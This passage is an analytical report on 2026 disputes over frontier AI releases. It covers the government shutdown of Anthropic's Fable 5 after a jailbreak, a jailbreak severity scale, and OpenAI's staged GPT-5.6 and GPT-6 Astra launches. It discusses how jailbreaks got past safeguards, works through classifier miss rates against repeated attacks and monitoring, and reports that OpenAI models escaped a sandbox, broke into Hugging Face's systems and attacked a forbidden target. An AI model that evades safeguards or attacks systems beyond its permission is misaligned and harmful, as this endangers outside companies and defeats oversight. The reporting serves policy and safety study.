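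Other testers had less success. Participants in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could not automate their attacks. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. The anonymous partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. UK AISI got further because its staff developed their own attack.

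Fable 5 was therefore much harder to misuse than earlier models, but a skilled team could get some harmful answers from it within a day. At launch, Anthropic disclosed UK AISI's progress and said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic notified the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

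That week, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major investor in Anthropic, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding.

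On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

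Friday 12 June went roughly as follows, in Eastern time:

- **Early in the day:** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.
- **1 pm:** The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. This is the account of a source at Anthropic.
- **5:21 pm:** Anthropic received an export-control directive from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce.
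- **About 10 pm:** Users lost access.

Lutnick required a licence for any export of the two models and for any access by foreign nationals, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News.

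He did cite legal authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground".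 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### Why everyone lost access

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because a Canadian engineer working in Seattle would also need a licence. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, which an email address or payment card does not establish.

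The problem was harder with business customers, many of whom connect to Claude through an API, which lets one program call another, and build the model into tools for their own employees and clients. Anthropic receives a request from the customer's software and may not know who typed it. Greenberg Traurig's law firm briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that such indirect use by a foreign employee could also be a deemed export. To keep the models running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed its customers to check all their users, but the directive took effect immediately.

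The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reported that many of the company's staff were born abroad and needed the models for their work. The ban was based on nationality, so it did not cover those who had become American citizens. The others could not use Anthropic's best models without a licence, even if their job was to test or improve the safeguards. This may have made it harder to make the repair that officials wanted.

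### Two accounts of the dispute

Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of how the dispute arose and how serious the jailbreak was:

| Question | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government object to the release? | It tried to get the release paused and failed | It had notice several times and did not object |
| What did the bypass show? | Access to dangerous cyber capabilities | One narrow jailbreak, with only verbal evidence from the government |
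| Could other models do the same? | No other model had passed the bar that Mythos set | Weaker public models could |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It dismissed a serious problem as isolated | It saw no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions |

The two answers to the first question may both be true. The official in Axios' *Scoop* who described the failed attempt to pause the release may have meant the talks on the morning of 12 June, when Fable 5 was already on sale. If so, the government may have raised no objection before the launch and then failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. If the official meant an attempt before 9 June, one of the accounts is wrong.

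Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence covered only what the government had supplied. By the evening of 12 June, the company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive, so it knew more about the alleged flaw than the complaint suggests.

Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Other experts told CyberScoop that nobody had shown that the bypass gave access to dangerous new capabilities. On 14 June security specialists published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* discusses the letter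 from the perspective of a group that helped to draft it.

This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But officials were also worried about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have a more capable model than Haiku 4.5, the one that succeeded in 88% of the Firefox attempts. Amazon's researchers had not got past all the safeguards, but UK AISI had made progress towards doing so.

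The demonstration exploit also fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that the bypass "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". In a later post, Anthropic classed searching for flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but listed exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. The practical harm was probably small, since weaker models could write the same code, but the request that the safeguards let through was not harmless.

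Anthropic's publicity may have contributed to the government's reaction. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who argued that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

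CAISI could have helped settle the technical question, but its public reports were reportedly paused, and it does not appear to have published a statement on Fable 5's safeguards. Its view is known only from others' accounts, and both sides cited it. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI may have judged the safeguards strong and still considered the remaining risk too high, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing its report.

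### The repair and its miss rate

Herrera and Nolan reported that senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no one knows how to build.

The two sides agreed on a more limited fix. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and CAISI tested the result. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which went to Opus 4.8 instead.

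A miss rate of 1% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% over 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100) and about 95% over 300. These figures are upper limits because Anthropic put the block rate *above* 99%. If the rate were 99.9%, the chance of a success in 100 tries would be about 10%.

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that has blocked one request will probably block a nearly identical one, so simple repetition may achieve little. But an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt.

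Monitoring also lowers the attacker's chances, because blocked requests leave a trace. Suppose each blocked try carries a 5% chance (an invented figure) that Anthropic notices and closes the account. On each try, the attacker then has a 1% chance of success and a 4.95% chance of losing the account. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is 1 / (1 + 4.95), or about 17%, however many tries the attacker makes. Opening new accounts would improve the odds but take effort, and it might attract attention. Since Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days, its staff could also discover a successful attempt afterwards.

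According to Anthropic, in the few cases where the technique still works, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is right, a criminal who got past the classifier would gain less than older models already offered. A serious attack also takes many steps. If five of them each required getting past the classifier, and the attacker had up to 100 independent tries at each, the chance of completing all five would be about 10% even without monitoring.

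The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not indicate how the classifier will perform against a new technique. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it measured.

### Clearance in two stages

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. He also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mayer Brown noted that these exemptions did not apply to Fable 5. UK AISI could still test Mythos 5, but Anthropic later withheld its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

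So the version without cyber safeguards returned before the version with them. This made sense if officials trusted a short list of defenders more than the safeguards. About 200 companies had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), so even the partners did not all get access back at once.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote in a public post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is notable because the president had signed an order four weeks earlier that expressly withheld authority for mandatory licensing.

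*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions of the clearance, based on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

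The same day, Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

1. **Early access.** For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated agencies will get earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will work beside the evaluators during testing.
2. **Information about safeguards.** The company will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for independent tests. It will also send agencies its reports on threats before it publishes them, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order created.
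3. **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and supply expertise and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with officials and competitors on voluntary security and evaluation standards for all frontier developers, and contribute tests and tools.

Anthropic presented these partly as an extension of nearly two years of work with government testers. They also overlap with Lutnick's conditions, especially on reporting misuse. His letter is not public, so it is unclear whether he could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to send staff to a test. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

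### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also proposed a way to rate jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on which ones are urgent. It drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published details at the beginning of July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is for information only, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors first score the jailbreak on four points:

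| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work at the first or second try |
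| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if engineers cannot fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have scored high for capability gain, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

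On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. UK AISI's jailbreak would probably have scored higher for breadth because it worked in several areas of hacking. An agreed scale could therefore have directed attention to the more worrying finding.

The scale might not have changed the government's decision, however. The score depends heavily on the first criterion, which the two sides disagreed about in June. Officials who did not trust Anthropic's comparison with other models would have had little reason to accept its score of zero. The scale also rates what a jailbreak has been shown to do, while officials were worried about what a better one might do. Independent testers could at least make the comparison more credible by running it themselves. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

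### Why earlier testing did not prevent the dispute

Testers had already found that the safeguards were weak. Anthropic's system card, which was public three days before the directive, reported that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak within hours. On the public evidence, this finding was more serious than Amazon's, but it was Amazon's that led to the shutdown.

One reason is that nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to stop a launch. Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks and relied on monitoring and quick repairs to limit the damage. If officials expected safeguards that nobody could bypass, almost any new finding would have looked like a failure. More testing would have found more jailbreaks without settling the disagreement over how serious they were.

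The people who had tested the model also did not make the decision. Amazon's warning reached the Treasury through a chief executive, and the secretary of commerce signed the directive. Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review, because this type of letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. CAISI's tests also seem to have had little influence. After the disagreement over Glasswing's partners, some security officials had less reason to accept Anthropic's assurance that the problem was minor.

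Timing also made the dispute more likely. UK AISI had only a few days with the final safeguards before the launch, and the American framework for early access was still two months away. A 30-day review could have given the testers time to finish and officials time to read their results. But it might not have given Anthropic a clear answer, because the order does not require the government to tell a developer whether it objects. In June the company took the lack of an objection as permission to go ahead, and officials acted three days later.

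Anthropic's four commitments should give officials earlier and better information about a model, and its engineers could immediately explain a finding like Amazon's. But the commitments do not settle who decides whether a jailbreak is serious enough to block a release, or when that decision must be made. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Congress would have to pass a law to create that process.

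## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: staged launches under government review

While Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline in June 2026, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. The White House asked OpenAI to start with a short list of customers, and it agreed without a directive like the one Anthropic had received. In September, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, after a government review under the new framework, and announced its own limits on who could use it.

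### The request before the launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the model launched. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also had meetings at the White House in early June. The company was already working with the administration on the release when Anthropic's models went offline on 12 June, so its cooperation did not begin as a reaction to that.

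Two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. (The directive to Anthropic came three days after a launch.) A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

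On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The same day, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would release the model first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

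Officials restricted GPT-5.6 before they had an agreed test of whether the order covered it. The benchmark and threshold for covered frontier models were not due until August.

Under its own rules, OpenAI rated Sol one level below Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Based on OpenAI's figures, the officials' comparison of Sol with Mythos was reasonable.

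OpenAI also gave its own reason for releasing the model in phases, writing that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It might therefore have staggered the launch anyway. But Axios reported that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions, with the government approving each customer and only about 20 getting access at first.

### How customers got onto the list

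The limited preview opened on Friday 26 June. The customers could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. Earlier that month, about ten times as many companies as were in the preview had been using Mythos through Anthropic's Glasswing programme.

The restriction covered all three models, even though OpenAI described Terra as roughly comparable to GPT-5.5, which it had already released. One possible reason is that all three got much better at writing exploits when they had more time to reason.

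According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives told reporters that the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. They said they could not share details of how the White House chose which customers to approve, and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. The executives expected to add more customers the following week, including some international partners.

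It is unclear which office made the final decision, what officials knew about each customer, and whether a rejected customer would ever find out. One clue is the earliest of ONCD's withheld messages about cleared partners, dated 25 June, the day before the preview. It may concern GPT-5.6, but it could also concern Mythos 5, which Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use again on 26 June.

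OpenAI's launch post referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose its customers and merely told officials who they were. Altman's memo, however, described a government power to approve them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company also told reporters on launch day that the government had approved the first users.

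The evidence favours the stronger description. Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff, and officials' feedback on the list would have served no purpose if they could not object to a name. The post's wording is accurate but omits the most important part of the government's role.

OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cybersecurity defenders and partners abroad. It had accepted the arrangement as the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

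### The end of the restriction

CAISI ran more tests during the preview. A source told Axios that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On 30 June, Anthropic promised a similar arrangement.

OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, and human testers continued their work during the preview. The company also wanted to find out whether its safeguards interrupted legitimate work too often, which it could learn only from real customers.

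Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models that Thursday. It also began expanding the preview worldwide, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for.

Axios' source and Quartz (2026) both said the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed out that the June order rules out mandatory licensing.

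This may be legally correct, since no known rule required OpenAI to wait, but it is misleading about the previous two weeks. OpenAI had said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and would rather not, and a week earlier Lutnick had written publicly about approving Fable 5.

The government's list ended in July, but OpenAI kept its own tiers of access after the preview. It had planned from the start to reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders after the general release.

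### Was this licensing?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who now criticizes its recent decisions, argued that the United States had run an "informal" licensing regime for AI since Mythos, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had earlier told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan also cite critics who fear the government could discriminate between companies, because it has published no criteria and offers no appeal.

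A licence is permission that someone must get before doing something. An American agency normally needs authority from Congress to require one. It then usually publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains its final version. Companies can challenge the rule, or the refusal of a licence, in court.

In practice, OpenAI needed the government's permission twice to release GPT-5.6. Officials approved the first customers, and OpenAI then waited for their agreement before it released the model to everyone. The arrangement had no stated penalty for refusing. Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company described its participation as voluntary. But the government had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks earlier, so OpenAI's managers had good reason to think that refusing could harm the company.

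Ball's description therefore fits the events of June and July well, even if a court might not call them licensing. The informal process also gave companies fewer protections than a formal system would have. A company can contest a written refusal much more easily than a request it has already accepted. A customer that officials removed from the list would be in an even weaker position, because it might never learn that it had been removed.

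The case for a short delay is that it gives defenders a head start on attackers. How much this helps depends on which organisations get early access. A bank given one of the 20 places would mostly protect itself, while the maker of a program used by thousands of hospitals could protect every hospital that installs its update, although 13 days may not be long enough for all of them to do so. Without the customers' names, outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose the organisations that could protect the most people.

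Delay also hurts security because defenders outside the preview have to wait as long as everyone else. OpenAI thought Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, which strengthens the argument for giving it to more defenders sooner. Delay is also less useful if attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, and Axios noted that American companies were competing with increasingly capable open models from China.

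Ball's complaint about the lack of rules still stands, although 13 days seems a reasonable delay for a model that could compete with Mythos, and the preview produced some useful testing. Officials could have imposed the same delay and still published the kinds of organisation that qualified, a deadline for each decision and a way to appeal. In June they could plausibly say that they had not had time, because the order was only three weeks old. They could no longer say that in August, when they presented a framework to leading developers and chose not to publish it.

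### The review of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them, the first time it had given any model that rating.

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes tests in which the company's experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combining them into a working attack. The experts then realised this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official version, which took 12 more hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra built a working exploit within 12 hours.

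Irregular, a private security laboratory, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Much less is known about the American government's review. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), an interview published on launch day, 3 September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and called the review a "productive process". He said it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." The interview does not identify the agencies, the tests or the results. Officials probably tested Astra's hacking ability, because the order's benchmark measures hacking, but Altman did not confirm this.

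The length of the review is also uncertain, though the framework allows up to 30 days. In August, OpenAI was still promising to ask government agencies to evaluate the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If the review began after OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, it lasted at most 27 days.

The system card does not fill these gaps. Its sections on outside evaluations of Astra list UK AISI, which tested the model's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it, and several private organisations, but no American agency. Some testers had little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days. It cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about how the model would act elsewhere, partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested.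 A government review of several weeks could have gone deeper, but the public has no results to show whether it did.

### OpenAI's own limits on Astra

OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework required the restrictions on Astra. Over several weeks, it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. An internal safety group then made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

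OpenAI first gave the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to vetted organisations and individuals who defend computer systems, through a form of access called Daybreak Blue. The company set Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. It also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

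In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit with its normal safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders use such exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous and to decide which flaws to repair first. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

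Organisations in the Daybreak programme got Astra first, on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the rollout started with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. Supporters of the GPT-5.6 preview could make the same argument for a head start.

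| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| State of the government's rules | Unfinished | Finished but unpublished |
| Source of the limits | Request from two White House offices | OpenAI, by its own account |
| First users | About 20 companies, from 26 June | Daybreak organisations, from 3 September |
| Planned or actual wait for wider access | 13 days | "In the coming days" |
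| Limits after wider release | Most sensitive functions for trusted users | Most advanced hacking functions for testers, then Daybreak Blue |
| Known American testing | Further tests by CAISI during the preview | A review before launch, agencies not named |

OpenAI rated Astra the more dangerous model, yet the government appears to have restricted it less. One explanation is that officials had a framework by then and could finish their review before the launch instead of during it. Astra's safeguards also seem stronger. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59% for Sol, but the test favours Astra because OpenAI built the attacks to defeat earlier models.

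OpenAI may also have adopted limits that it expected officials to ask for, in which case the government would have influenced the launch without making a request. ONCD's messages about cleared partners continue until 17 September, two weeks after the launch, so officials may have approved some of Astra's early users. The main evidence that OpenAI chose the limits itself is the company's own account, and no report of a government request contradicts it.

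### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, though not Astra, had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

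The incident showed that a model could attack an outside company without being asked. Officials had justified the limits on GPT-5.6 mainly by its hacking ability and the need for adequate safeguards. A review based on those concerns can show that a model is good at hacking without showing that it will hack the wrong target when it gets stuck.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test for this. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test system. The model had no permission to attack this second target. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this result covers only two planted services and does not prove that Astra would respect every boundary. UK AISI's simulations did produce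 some attacks outside the permitted scope.

The result for Sol is striking because the model had been on general release since 9 July. The company had chosen extreme cases and removed the safeguards, so ordinary customers may not have faced the same behaviour. But a reviewer would want this kind of information before advising on a launch.

It is unclear whether OpenAI told government reviewers about the incident before it told the public. Its September post on Astra and the system card's account of the incident describe the changes that followed, but neither mentions notifying reviewers. Those who examined Astra in August could at least have read the July disclosure. CAISI could have used the information when it tested GPT-5.6 only if OpenAI had discovered the attack and told officials in time.

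OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident. It isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring. It kept some larger training runs on hold for longer, restarting a major one on 28 August. Government testers face a similar danger because they also often test models with the safeguards off. If a model can break out of its developer's sandbox, a reviewer who receives a version without safeguards needs an environment at least as secure as the developer's.

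### GPT-6.2 Astra in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The published government results come from UK AISI's simulated network attack and were released two weeks after the launch. They measure the model's abilities, so they provide little evidence about whether its safeguards were ready for public release. SecureBio's 18-day review is better documented, but SecureBio is a private organisation and mainly examined biological risks.

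The American government may well have reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra too. OpenAI had accepted a review of the first Astra, and Altman told Axios in September that close work with safety institutes would become more important as models improved. But ONCD's index of messages about cleared partners ends two months before GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, so it cannot show whether officials approved any of the model's first users. For the first Astra, the main public evidence of an American review is still a remark Altman made in an interview.

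## The American request to test before Britain does

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from ONCD, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June.

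### The official reasons

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Security is a good reason to delay access for foreign customers, because a country whose defenders get a strong hacking model first can repair its networks before anyone else has the same tool. It is a less convincing reason to delay access for an allied government's test laboratory. UK AISI's staff report the flaws they find to the developer, and the repairs protect American users too.

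The claim about policy is hard to reconcile with earlier practice. The American and British institutes tested two models in parallel in 2024, and UK AISI attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the days before its launch in June 2026. UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. The official may have meant only that American agencies go first, since they had also reviewed Astra. Nobody has published which government received Astra first.

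Executive Order 14409 does not allow ONCD to forbid a company to work with a foreign government, so this was legally only a request. However, the Department of Commerce had barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June, and both companies knew it could try to do so again. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

### Mythos 5.1 and the reported second refusal

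By the time the request became public, Anthropic had already kept one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in its announcement as "only available to a set of US organisations", and was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

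The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

The British response was mild. Henry de Zoete, who runs UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

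It is not certain that Anthropic was following the White House's request. Politico wrote that the company appeared to have agreed to it so far. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports more definitely that the White House ordered companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released the model on September 1, so the order must have come either just before the release or earlier than Butcher reports. Anthropic had also agreed in June to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, which might have been reason enough for the restriction.

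The evidence for a second refusal is weaker. On 25 September Kelly wrote in ITPro that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. Kelly links the second refusal to 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The article is based on Politico's account of the request, and ITPro had no confirmation from either company. The headline reads only that they "could withhold" models. Stan, writing the same day, names only Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may well have kept Opus 5.5 from the institute, but only the first refusal is documented.

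### What Britain had relied on

UK AISI cannot compel companies to hand over models, so its access has always depended on their consent. It had funding and a record of useful work to offer them. Bloomberg called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. On 30 April it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the institute's hardest set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 needed less than 11 minutes for one task that the institute thought would take a human expert about 12 hours.

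These results are useful because the same testers gave competing companies' models the same tasks. A developer can't easily make such a comparison because it doesn't have its competitors' unprotected models. The institute can make one only if several developers cooperate at about the same time, and if one refuses, the comparison omits its model.

Voluntary access worked while a developer had only its own interests to consider. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had to weigh a request from their own government against an arrangement with a foreign one. They faced no legal penalty for refusing Britain and no stated penalty for refusing the White House, but they had more to lose by refusing the White House. The memorandum between the American and British institutes covers model testing, but it did not stop another part of the American government from intervening.

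### Access restored

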